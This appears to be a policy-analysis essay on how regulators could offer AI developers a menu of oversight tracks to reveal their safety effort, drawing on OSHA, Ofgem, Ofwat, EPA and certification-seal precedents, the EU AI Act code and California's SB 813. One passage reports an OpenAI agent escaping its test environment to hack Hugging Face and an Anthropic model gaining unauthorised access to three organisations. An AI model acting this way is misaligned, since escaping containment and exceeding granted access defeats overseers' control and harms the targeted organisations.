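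When more companies split the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

Under this model, joining the open track could also slow a developer's rivals. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the model's three creators work, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully. Deep audits could make such a commitment convincing, and the diligent developer would then lose less than 25 by joining. Its rivals would have to know about the commitment, so the regulator should publish each developer's choice.

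In the model, extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. They can make AGI safer when there are few companies, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A regulator that rewards developers with computing power could therefore raise the risk in a crowded market.

The effect of adding competitors is uncertain. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, modelled a dangerous race in which extra players reduce recklessness. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. If AI developers behaved like this, they might all pick the same track, however much safety cost them.

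A menu with rewards of this size would probably stop working near the end of a race. If being first is worth $100 billion, a delay that lowers a developer's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point costs it $100 million, ten times what the diligent developer gains on the open track. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that verification slows a race during development but makes its final stage less stable. A compulsory rule would remove much of the loss from delay because it would delay every competitor. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that companies may support industry-wide rules for this reason, even if they aren't especially public-spirited.

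### Comparing the two tracks

The regulator can check whether developers have sorted themselves by effort by auditing a random sample on each track and comparing the results. Developers on the standard track have not promised high effort, so a "fault" here means only that auditors did not find high effort. With the error rates used earlier, perfect sorting would produce faults in 10% of audits on the open track and 80% on the standard track. Similar rates on both tracks would suggest that a developer's choice of track reveals little about its effort.

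These audits can set off the ratchet again. A developer on the standard track that is found to be diligent can expect a worse offer next year, so it has a reason to hide its effort or not to make it. Auditors could report only the totals for each track to the officials who set rewards, but with a handful of developers, officials could still infer a lot about each one from the totals.

If every developer chooses the same track, the regulator has no groups to compare. When they all join the open track, audits can show whether they are all diligent or the expected penalty is too low. It is harder to tell why none would join. The reward may be too small, or diligent developers may be hiding their diligence or afraid of falling behind. Those hiding it should join in the programme's last year, when the regulator can no longer use what it learns to worsen their terms.

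Insurance economists have long made comparisons of this kind. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) proposed a general test and applied it to French car insurance. As *Beyond Testing* (Einav, Finkelstein and Levin, 2009) explains, the test compares customers who look the same to the insurer to see whether those who chose more cover have more accidents. If they do, either they knew something about their own risk or the extra cover made them careless. Chiappori and Salanié found no link between cover and accidents, but *Asymmetric information in insurance* (Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues) later found one in a French dataset. Studies of other insurance markets have also reached conflicting results.

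The equivalent for AI would be fewer faults on the open track than among similar developers on the standard one. But this difference could arise without any sorting by type. Suppose high effort costs each of ten developers exactly 30, so that they don't mind which track they take, and five happen to choose each. Audits lead the five on the open track to make high effort, while the other five don't. The tracks then differ as much as possible, but the regulator has learned nothing about anyone's costs from their choice. The open track has still produced high effort, which may be what the regulator cares about most, but the regulator would be wrong to treat the other five as a different kind of company.

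To tell the two explanations apart, the regulator would need to observe both groups under the same terms. Einav and colleagues recommend using experiments, or chance events, that move people between contracts. An AI regulator could compare the efforts of the two groups of developers in the year before it announced the menu.

The test can also miss private information that exists. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) studied long-term care insurance in the United States and found two kinds of buyer. Some knew that they were likely to need care. Others had a strong taste for insurance and were less likely to need care than insurers expected. The two groups cancelled out, so people with more insurance were no more likely to need care overall. On the AI menu, the open track might attract three diligent developers and two careless ones that want government contracts, while the standard track attracts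 three careful start-ups with no use for the reward and two careless firms. Accurate auditors would find two careless developers on each track, so the test would show no difference between them.

The regulator should also compare similar developers. If the open track attracts mostly large companies, and large companies have better safety teams, the regulator could have predicted the difference between tracks from company size without offering a menu. Chiappori and Salanié's test therefore compares people who share every characteristic that the insurer can see. Splitting ten developers by size alone may leave only two or three in each group.

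Finally, auditors may be better at finding faults on one track. A developer that has agreed to deep audits may hand over its records promptly, while one on the standard track resists. If auditors detect missing effort only 40% of the time on the standard track, then under perfect sorting they would find an average of two faults among five developers there instead of four. Insurance has the same problem, since people with generous cover report more of their small losses. To deal with it, some researchers count only accidents involving at least two drivers. An AI regulator could likewise give more weight to incidents that outsiders would have learned about anyway.

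### When there are only ten developers

Suppose the regulator avoids all these problems and audits ten developers, five on each track. It finds faults at none of the developers on the open track and four of those on the standard track. There are 210 ways to choose four developers from ten, and in only five of them are all four on the standard track. Counting the reverse result as well, chance alone would produce a split this uneven 10 / 210 = 4.8% of the time, just under the 5% threshold that researchers usually use. A split of one against five gives the same figure. The probability is 17% for none against three and 21% for one against four.

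Even if developers had sorted themselves perfectly, auditors with the usual error rates would produce a significant result only about 54% of the time. That is poor value for ten deep audits costing $50 million. With ten developers on each track, the figure would rise to 84%, but a regulator of frontier AI has only a few companies to study. Repeating the audits every year adds less evidence than it seems to, because a company that skimped last year will probably skimp again.

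A result that isn't significant at the 5% level can still be informative. Finding no faults on one track and three on the other is nearly nine times as likely under perfect sorting as it would be if half the developers on each track skimped. A regulator that initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 90% confident that sorting is perfect. But this calculation considers only those two explanations, and it relies on knowing the auditors' error rates, which are hard to estimate from a few audits.

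The regulator will therefore learn more by examining each developer closely than by counting faults. On the open track, auditors can check whether safety spending rose when the company joined or was already high, and what happened when a safety problem threatened a launch date. Postponing a valuable release for six weeks over a problem nobody outside the company knew about is better evidence of safety effort than a clean audit score. On the standard track, auditors can look for the reason the company declined the reward. An internal estimate that high effort would cost 60 suggests a high-cost developer. A memo about next year's terms suggests a developer that is hiding its true costs, and one about a rival's launch suggests a developer that is racing. Such documents are most convincing if the company wrote them before it knew the regulator would ask for them.

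## What happened when other regulators offered a choice

Regulators of workplaces, utilities and factories have offered companies menus since the 1990s, and private bodies have run similar schemes. Five of these programmes show how firms choose in practice. Firms in a programme may look better than those outside it for two reasons, and we need to separate these reasons to learn from the programmes.

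Suppose members of a safety programme have 8 injuries a year per 100 workers and non-members have 12. If the members already had 8 before they joined, the programme attracted safer firms, which researchers call selection. If they had 12 before, and non-members have not changed, the programme probably made its members safer, which is an effect. A menu needs selection if it is meant to reveal a firm's type, and an effect if it is meant to reduce harm. Comparing how much each group's injury rate changed removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it does not correct for trends that already differed.

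### Join a safety programme or expect an inspection

In early 1993 the Maine office of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, offered a choice to the 200 employers in the state with the most serious injuries and illnesses. An employer could agree to inspect its own sites, write a plan within 30 days, remove the hazards within a year and report every quarter, and OSHA would not fine it as long as it made an honest effort. An employer that declined stayed on a list for frequent and rigorous inspections.

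*Maine Top 200* (Russ Linden & Associates, 1997), a consultancy's favourable account, reports that 198 of the 200 took the first option, so the choice revealed almost nothing about them.

Behaviour seems to have improved. In the first two years, staff at the 190 companies still taking part found 180,390 hazards, and the companies corrected about 70% of them. OSHA's inspectors had found 34,000 violations in thousands of Maine workplaces over the previous eight years. Workers' compensation claims fell by 47.3% at the participating companies, compared with 27% for all Maine employers. The difference from other employers may be larger, because the 27% includes the participants, who had about 45% of the state's injuries. If they also had 45% of the claims, claims elsewhere fell by only about 10%.

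Some of this fall would have happened anyway. Levine warned Congress that injury rates usually decline soon after a spike, whether or not an inspector visits. Suppose many workplaces average 10 injuries a year, but each has either 6 or 14 in any one year, by chance. If a regulator picks the workplaces with 14, their average will fall to 10 the next year, a drop of 29%, even if the regulator does nothing.

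Maine's 200 included most of the state's largest companies, whose totals depend less on chance, so this probably explains only part of their improvement. The problem is more serious for a later programme in Wisconsin. Gregory Watchman, then running OSHA, told Congress in 1997 that the programme's 200 participants had cut their injury rates by an average of 29.5%, but he gave no figure for comparable employers outside the programme.

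In November 1997 OSHA extended the idea to much of the country as the Cooperative Compliance Program. OSHA had collected injury records from 80,000 worksites. According to ISHN's *All about OSHA's Cooperative Compliance Program* (2000), a trade magazine article, 12,250 of them had injury rates almost double the national average. The 500 with the worst rates or records faced an inspection without being offered a choice.

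OSHA (1997) set out the terms of a partnership programme that employers could join or decline. An employer that declined could expect a comprehensive inspection by the end of 1999. One that joined had to correct hazards, involve its workers and run a full safety and health programme. Its chance of a planned inspection over two years fell to at most 30%, or 10% for a small employer that also used the state's safety advisers. Relias Media's *DOL defends partnership program in court* reports that OSHA invited 12,000 employers and that more than 10,000, or 87%, accepted.

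These terms gave employers a strong reason to join but a much weaker one to keep their promises. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspection costs any employer $100,000 in fines and disruption, and that the safety programme costs a well-run employer $50,000 and a badly run one $150,000. OSHA could put an employer that broke its promises back on the main inspection list, so assume that an employer caught skimping always faces a second inspection. Costs in the table are in thousands of dollars.

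| | Well-run employer | Badly run employer |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 100 | 100 |
| Join and comply | 50 + 30 = 80 | 150 + 30 = 180 |
| Join and skimp | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 30 = 60 |

Both employers do best by joining and skimping. To keep the badly run employer out, OSHA would have had to make an employer caught skimping lose about $233,000 on top of the first inspection. The expected penalty was too small for the gap, as in the two-track example.

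OSHA also used inspections mainly to discourage employers from declining its offer. This left fewer inspections for the employers that had promised the most, even though sorting employers by their safety effort depends on auditing that group.

Real employers had other reasons to comply. Fewer injuries meant lower compensation costs, and a worker's complaint could still bring an inspector. In Maine, OSHA made 447 follow-up inspections in four years and only three companies failed, though the inspectors were checking whether companies had followed their own plans. OSHA also probably wasn't trying to find out which employers were diligent. It already knew which ones had high injury rates and wanted nearly all of them to improve, so pooling on the demanding option was a success for its purpose.

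Nobody found out whether the national programme could repeat Maine's results. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in early 1998, and the court suspended the programme while it considered the case. OSHA had planned to compare participants with non-participants every year for five years.

In April 1999 the D.C. Circuit appeals court struck the programme down in *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor*. OSHA argued that joining was voluntary and that an employer faced no legal penalty for declining. The judges replied that a comprehensive inspection could be as onerous as a fine, and called the voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". They ruled that because the programme demanded more than the law did, it was in practice a new safety standard, and OSHA should have consulted the public before imposing it.

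The court left OSHA free to try again after a proper consultation, and did not decide whether the inspections would have violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. It also suggested that OSHA would have had a better case if employers had only been replacing an official inspection with an equivalent one of their own. OSHA lost the cooperative option, but the Labor Secretary said that inspections of the most dangerous workplaces would continue, according to Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court*.

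### Menus for honest forecasts

The closest real counterparts to Laffont and Tirole's menus come from British utilities. Ofgem, the energy regulator, decides in advance how much the companies that run local electricity networks may recover from customers. A company that can inflate its forecast of spending may get a larger allowance and keep part of what it does not spend. From a company's forecast, Ofgem's menu determined three things:

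- an allowance, which gave a weight of 75% to Ofgem's own estimate of efficient spending and 25% to the company's forecast;
- the share of any underspending that the company kept, and of any overspending that it bore;
- an upfront reward or penalty.

A company's payoff was the upfront amount plus its share of the difference between the allowance and its actual spending. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reproduced the full matrix of payoffs in *British Gas Trading Limited*, its ruling on a dispute about the scheme. The table works out one row of that matrix, for a company that spends exactly what Ofgem thought efficient. All amounts except the share are percentages of Ofgem's estimate.

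| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Gain or loss from sharing | Upfront amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The last row does not quite add up because of rounding. Without the upfront amount, the company would do best by forecasting 130, which would bring it 3.4. With the upfront amount, it does best by honestly forecasting 100. An honest forecast also pays best in each of the other rows. For example, a company that expects to spend 120 loses 9.3 if it forecasts 120 and 10.3 if it forecasts 100.

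A company that expects to spend little also expects to underspend, so it values a large share more than a company that expects to spend a lot does. The menu therefore meets the single-crossing condition.

However, the matrix's penalty for exaggeration was small. A company's share fell by half a percentage point for each point it added to its forecast, so a forecast d points too high cost the company d²/400 percent of spending. An exaggeration of 10 points cost 0.25%, and one of 5 points cost about 0.06%.

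This calculation takes Ofgem's estimate as fixed, but Ofgem based it partly on the companies' submissions. In the row above, each point added to the estimate is worth about 0.6 to the company, so an exaggeration of 10 pays off if it raises the estimate by more than about 0.4. Even a menu designed to make accurate forecasts the most profitable can reward inflated ones if the regulator relies on the firms' submissions to set its estimate.

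The companies' behaviour is harder to establish. Ofgem first accepted the plans of four of the 14 local electricity companies, all owned by one group, and gave them an upfront reward of 2.5% of spending and a 70% share. The other ten, in five groups, had to submit revised plans under the menu. Their final forecasts were 3.8% to 13.4% above Ofgem's estimates. If the group whose forecast was furthest above Ofgem's estimate spent only what Ofgem thought necessary, it would still gain 1.2% of spending, compared with 1.7% if it had forecast accurately.

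Ofgem's estimates may have been too low, so high forecasts alone do not prove that these groups exaggerated. Comparing forecasts with later spending is a better test. Ofgem reported in a set of workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), that more than halfway through the price controls for three of its sectors, companies' forecasts were systematically higher than what they now expected to spend. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be real savings, but it could not separate companies that had found better ways of working from those that had asked for too much at the start.

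Ofgem also changed the terms of the menu for electricity companies. It had announced that a company matching Ofgem's estimate would earn no extra reward. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem tightened its estimates, so no company on the menu would have earned anything. It then moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9, which raised every upfront amount and, by Ofgem's own figures, cost customers about £290 million.

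British Gas, which buys network services, appealed. It argued that the change could not improve plans that companies had already submitted, and would teach them to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would lose faith in the scheme if better forecasts never earned a reward. Both arguments were about what companies would expect in the next round, and Ofgem could have avoided them by fixing its method in advance. *Electricity distribution*, a summary by the consultancy Oxera, reports that the authority partly upheld this part of the appeal and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

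Ofgem considered making the menu stricter. In an illustrative version, the company's share of any savings ran from 80% for the lowest forecasts to 20% for the highest, which doubled the cost of exaggeration to d²/200. A company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million through its inaccuracy under Ofgem's existing menu for gas distribution, but would lose £2 million under the stricter one. However, a company that keeps only 20% of its savings has little reason to look for any, so customers would get more honest forecasts but less efficient companies.

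Utility Week, a trade magazine, reported that Ofgem planned to remove the menu and the early acceptance of good plans. Ofgem now judges business plans directly. Oxera (2025) reports that in the latest round, outcomes ranged from a penalty to a reward of about 0.12 percentage points of return on equity, and six of eight companies earned rewards.

Ofwat, the water regulator, made a different mistake in its 2014 price review by letting companies choose their final place on the menu after it had published its own estimates. By then, Ofwat could learn nothing from a company's choice that it would use. *A Step In The Right Direction* (2015), a review by CCWater, the consumer body for water, points out that companies also gain an advantage if the regulator reveals its estimates too early.

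Most companies did not use the choice. Ofwat listed 28 decisions by 18 companies, because ten of them chose separately for water and wastewater. In 21 of the 28, companies kept the position implied by their business plans. The other seven decisions came from six companies, which moved to a lower figure each time.

Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) explains why so few did. A company that cut its spending by 10% would earn 5.00 if it had stayed at 100 on the menu and 5.10 if it had correctly chosen 90. Two of the companies that moved told Anglian they did so to keep their figures simple. Eleven of the 12 companies that answered Anglian's survey rated the importance of the menu choice at 1 or 2 out of 5.

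Ten of the same 12 gave 4 or 5 to Ofwat's announcement that it would also grade every business plan. Companies badly wanted to be in the top category, or at least to avoid the bottom one, and they responded without knowing the criteria or the size of the reward. The survey is small, and Anglian is a regulated company that wanted Ofwat to drop menus, but Ofwat's list of choices supports Anglian's view that the menu hardly mattered.

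For the next review, Ofwat replaced the menu with a scheme that was not designed to encourage honest forecasts. According to Ofgem's slides, a company that spent 110 would lose 5 if it had forecast 100 and 6 if it had forecast 110. Whatever a company expected to spend, a low forecast left it at least as well off as a higher one, so the regulator could no longer infer its costs from its forecast. The company's only reason to forecast higher was the fear that the regulator would use a low forecast to cut its allowance.

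### Recognition for good environmental performers

Besides offering discounts for self-reported violations, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to reward firms that did more than the law required, through its Performance Track programme, which ran from 2000 to 2009. According to the agency's own description, *Performance Track Gets Great Results*, a facility needed an internal system for managing its environmental impact, goals for the next three years and work with its local community. In return it got mainly public recognition. RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* also lists regulatory benefits and a more open relationship with regulators. More than 400 facilities joined, and others could stay under the ordinary rules.

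*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) examined who took part in Performance Track and other voluntary EPA programmes. It found that members could not be shown to be top environmental performers, though the EPA had repeatedly claimed that Performance Track was attracting the nation's best. Members stood out most for their readiness to engage with government and community groups.

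The programme had thus sorted facilities by whether their staff already dealt with officials, rather than by how much they polluted. Suppose recognition is worth 5 to every facility. Applying, setting goals and holding meetings costs 2 at a facility whose staff already deal with officials and 8 at one whose staff do not. The first facility joins and the second stays out, even if the second pollutes far less. Membership would reveal low pollution only if meeting the entry requirements cost clean facilities less than dirty ones.

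Stricter requirements would also have needed larger rewards to change what facilities did. If the EPA had required facilities to spend 20 on cutting pollution in return for a reward worth 5, only those that were going to spend that much anyway would have joined. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the programme was inherently limited in the environmental gains it could bring about, and that it was a poor substitute for ordinary regulation.

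RAND judged Performance Track more favourably, finding mixed success in its concepts, design and implementation. It thought that the EPA should keep looking for new approaches to complement traditional rules. The agency ended the programme early in the Obama administration. Members did report improvements, but meeting their goals is weak evidence that the programme had an effect, because facilities volunteered their own goals and may have chosen ones they already expected to meet.

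### Badges that nobody checked

The American chemical industry started a scheme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the scheme's codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but firms could stay out of the association. In its early years, the scheme had no independent inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

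*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. It adjusted for the size and type of each firm's facilities. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the scheme began.

These findings separately concern which firms joined and how membership affected them. Dirtier firms had more reason to want a better reputation, and because nobody checked whether members followed the codes, the codes did not keep those firms out. The slower improvement is harder to interpret. Membership may have reduced the pressure on firms to clean up, or members may have had plants that were harder to improve. Still, the slower improvement is evidence against a large benefit from membership. Responsible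 Care still exists, but the association later required independent certification, so King and Lenox's results describe the scheme before it had outside checks.

Privacy seals for websites show the same problem more starkly. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, let websites display its seal if they paid a fee and met its standards for handling personal data. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal, using automated safety tests for behaviour such as sending spam or spreading unwanted software. About 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

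A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. Certified sites were still worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. That comparison left out simple sites, such as a club's home page, which have no use for a seal and little opportunity to cheat, and so might explain part of the difference. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

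The seal cost an untrustworthy site little more than a trustworthy one and may have been worth more to it, since its visitors had more reason to hesitate, so Spence's condition fails. Edelman's comparison is evidence about which sites got the seal. It cannot show whether certification changed how any site behaved, because it does not follow sites from before they were certified.

Like the factory auditors in Gujarat, TRUSTe was paid by the sites it certified. In 2014 it settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law. The commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

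### What carries over to a few large AI developers

OSHA's high acceptance rates would probably carry over to AI developers, most of whom would join the open track if the alternative were a certain and unpleasant audit. An AI regulator could also make its threat more believable than OSHA's. If every employer had declined, OSHA would have needed up to 12,000 comprehensive inspections in about two years, and according to *Maine Top 200* it carried out about 24,000 inspections of all kinds in 1996. An AI regulator could manage ten deep audits a year, provided enough auditors exist.

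But the regulator would learn little from a choice that nearly every developer makes. Developers would also have less reason of their own to keep their promises than Maine's employers, which saved on compensation when they prevented injuries. The regulator would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the expected penalty to make developers keep their promises.

An American regulator would face OSHA's legal problem too. If the open track demands more than the law does and the standard track guarantees a deep audit, a court may treat the menu as a compulsory rule. The agency would then need a public consultation, and perhaps new legislation. Large AI developers can afford to sue. A menu that offers a real reward for choosing the open track and leaves the standard track no worse than before would be easier to defend in court, though it costs more.

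Ofgem could compare a company's forecast with its actual spending at the end of the period, but an AI regulator has no such figure for a developer's total safety effort. The regulator could still use the same arithmetic for the parts of that effort that auditors can measure, such as the share of computing power that a developer uses for safety research.

The small number of developers would make the weakness in Ofgem's menu worse. Suppose a regulator asks ten developers what high safety effort will cost them and uses the average as its estimate. If one developer adds 10 to its forecast, the estimate rises by 1, well above the 0.4 at which the exaggeration becomes profitable on a matrix like Ofgem's. The developer's best exaggeration would be about 12. The regulator would need around 25 similar developers to make an exaggeration of 10 unprofitable. It could instead base each developer's estimate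 only on the others' answers, but the others might then exaggerate to help that developer, and such a small group could easily agree to do this.

Water companies' eagerness for a good grade is more encouraging. AI developers compete for staff and customers who care about safety, so a public grade might influence them more than a modest payment. Performance Track and TRUSTe suggest that a regulator that rewards documents, meetings and promises will attract developers that are good at producing them. The regulator should instead award the grade after a deep audit and be willing to withdraw it.

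With only ten developers, an AI regulator cannot expect a clear answer from repeating King and Lenox's comparison. It could still make the mistake Levine described, because a developer that joins the open track after a year of embarrassing incidents will probably have fewer the next year, whatever it does about safety.

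## The choices AI developers face today, read as menus

AI developers in Europe can already choose between regulatory options, and American legislators have proposed several more. The rewards for choosing a more demanding option are mostly legal certainty or protection from lawsuits. To judge whether such options would sort developers by their safety effort, we can ask how much the options differ, whether the demanding one is easier for diligent developers to meet than for others, what a developer loses by skimping on safety, and which developers have chosen which option.

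### Signing the European code of practice

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models pose. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, in The Standard, reports that 13 independent experts wrote the code, and that companies that don't sign miss out on the legal certainty it provides.

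According to TechInformed, a company that doesn't sign the code of practice has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under official guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies should expect more requests for information and to give more detailed answers (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that observers expected smaller fines for signatories.

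The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese developer is on the list.

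These choices are weak evidence of safety effort. The Act imposes the same duties on a company whether or not it signs the code, so signing mainly determines how the company will prove that it meets them. Many signatories do not build the most advanced models, so the safety chapter requires nothing of them. Meta may have refused because of the copyright chapter, the transparency chapter or a general dislike of European regulation. When Stelling and colleagues graded safety frameworks, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed.

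xAI's choice is harder still to explain by the cost of safety. A developer that found safety effort expensive would be expected to avoid the safety chapter first, but xAI accepted that chapter and called the rest of the code "overreach". Given the missing report on Grok 4, this looks more like a judgment about copyright and disclosure than evidence of diligence. Politics may also have affected American companies' decisions, since the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign.

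### Less scrutiny as a reward

Lighter scrutiny is an odd reward in a menu meant to reveal safety effort, because it is worth most to a developer that skimps on safety. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, inspects 10% of signatories and 20% of other developers each year. Assume the error rates used earlier, and that a developer it faults loses $150 million. The table shows expected annual losses in millions of dollars.

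| | Outside the code | Inside the code | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer making high effort | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Developer skimping | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The skimping developer gains eight times as much by signing. Smaller fines for signatories would widen the difference. OSHA's national programme had the same weakness, because it offered fewer inspections to the employers that promised the most.

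The code could offset this by making skimping easier to recognise, because a signatory has accepted a specific list of practices, whereas an outsider can argue that its own methods are just as good. If inspectors detected skimping 80% of the time inside the code but only 40% outside it, a skimping developer would expect to lose 12 either way. Lighter scrutiny would then give it no reason to sign, though it might still want the legal certainty.

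Penalties have applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models (including their source code) and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph notes that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Refusing to provide information or access can cost a developer 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

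The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv could not get the recipients' names from the Commission.

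The Commission said more in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had questioned both companies about incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

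Both companies had signed the code but still faced formal questions after something went wrong. This is reasonable, and it keeps some pressure on signatories. But if signing doesn't visibly reduce scrutiny, its only advantage over not signing is legal certainty. Such questions could also lead developers to volunteer less information, unless the office is at least as strict with those that disclose little.

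The office can also bargain with individual developers. If a developer under examination offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A diligent developer should be able to offer more than a high-cost one, because keeping them costs it less. The offer would reveal something about the developer's costs if the office checks whether it keeps its commitments.

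That takes staff, but Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also says it prefers to start with informal dialogues with developers. The closest precedent is the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission's early cases produced no fines in the first year.

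### How California's menu lost its reward

California came closer to enacting a menu that rewards extra safety effort. Its bill SB 813 began dealing with AI in March 2025, in a draft described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025). Under that draft, the state's attorney general would authorise private bodies to certify AI models and applications whose developers had taken "heightened care". If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a defence against lawsuits, except for intentional misconduct.

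The bill went through several designs before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions.

| Version | What a developer could choose | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification by a private body | A near-complete defence against lawsuits over injury or damage |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The same | A presumption that it took due care, which evidence could overturn |
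| Early 2026 | Assessment by an independent body that a state commission approves | No legal protection |
| July 2026 | Audit against a minimum or an advanced safety standard | A court could consider the audit, whichever standard it used |
| Enacted | A voluntary audit, with neither of the two standards | A court can consider the audit |

The July draft most resembled the two-track example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the minimum standard would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and the advanced standard would have tested whether it substantially exceeded the law's requirements. One supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, said this would give developers that exceed the minimum a credible way to show it. TechNet, a trade association, objected that each state might define "exceeding" differently.

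But the draft offered no larger reward for meeting the advanced standard. An audit would have carried the same weight in court under either standard, so a developer would have chosen the advanced one only for the reputation it would bring. If that reputation were worth 5 to every developer and the advanced standard required the full high effort, even the diligent developer would lose 15 by choosing it.

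The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission and both standards. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law defines an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit does not cover effort beyond compliance. No developer has to commission an audit. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the framework voluntary, although some press coverage spoke of new audit requirements.

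An audit still has one small benefit for the developer. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that the audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards, so the clause may add very little. Suppose a developer expects to pay 20 a year in lawsuits and an audit reduces this by a tenth. The saving of 2 would not cover a deep audit, which costs 5, let alone high safety effort.

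SB 813 may still help a future menu by increasing the supply of auditors. Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (Fox-Sowell 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Under SB 813, audited companies may pay the approved bodies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prevents the crudest bribes, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

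### The argument over safe harbours

The original idea for SB 813's legal protection came partly from Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill. His proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that check whether they meet a heightened standard of care. In exchange, victims could not sue those developers over harm caused by users who misuse their models.

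Ball argues that government agencies adapt too slowly for a technology that changes this fast. Under Ball's proposal, several government-authorised private bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking. They would oversee whole companies instead of single models, because developers now update models almost weekly. Company-level oversight would suit a menu aimed at safety effort, since much of that effort goes into a company's research and internal procedures. A safe harbour also needs no public money, so it may be the only large reward many regulators can offer.

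The case against it is mostly about incentives. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, developers and the companies that use their models take care partly because they fear lawsuits. Under the March 2025 draft, if a company had put a certified system into its self-driving cars despite noticing serious faults, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars would have had no claim against the company or the developer. The committee's staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients.

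The second objection matters more for sorting. Suppose protection is worth 30 to each developer, one certifier demands high safety effort, and another accepts documents costing 5. Both developers would go to the lenient certifier and gain 25, and the regulator would learn nothing from their certificates. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. In the March 2025 draft, the main safeguard was the attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's authority. However, the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence.

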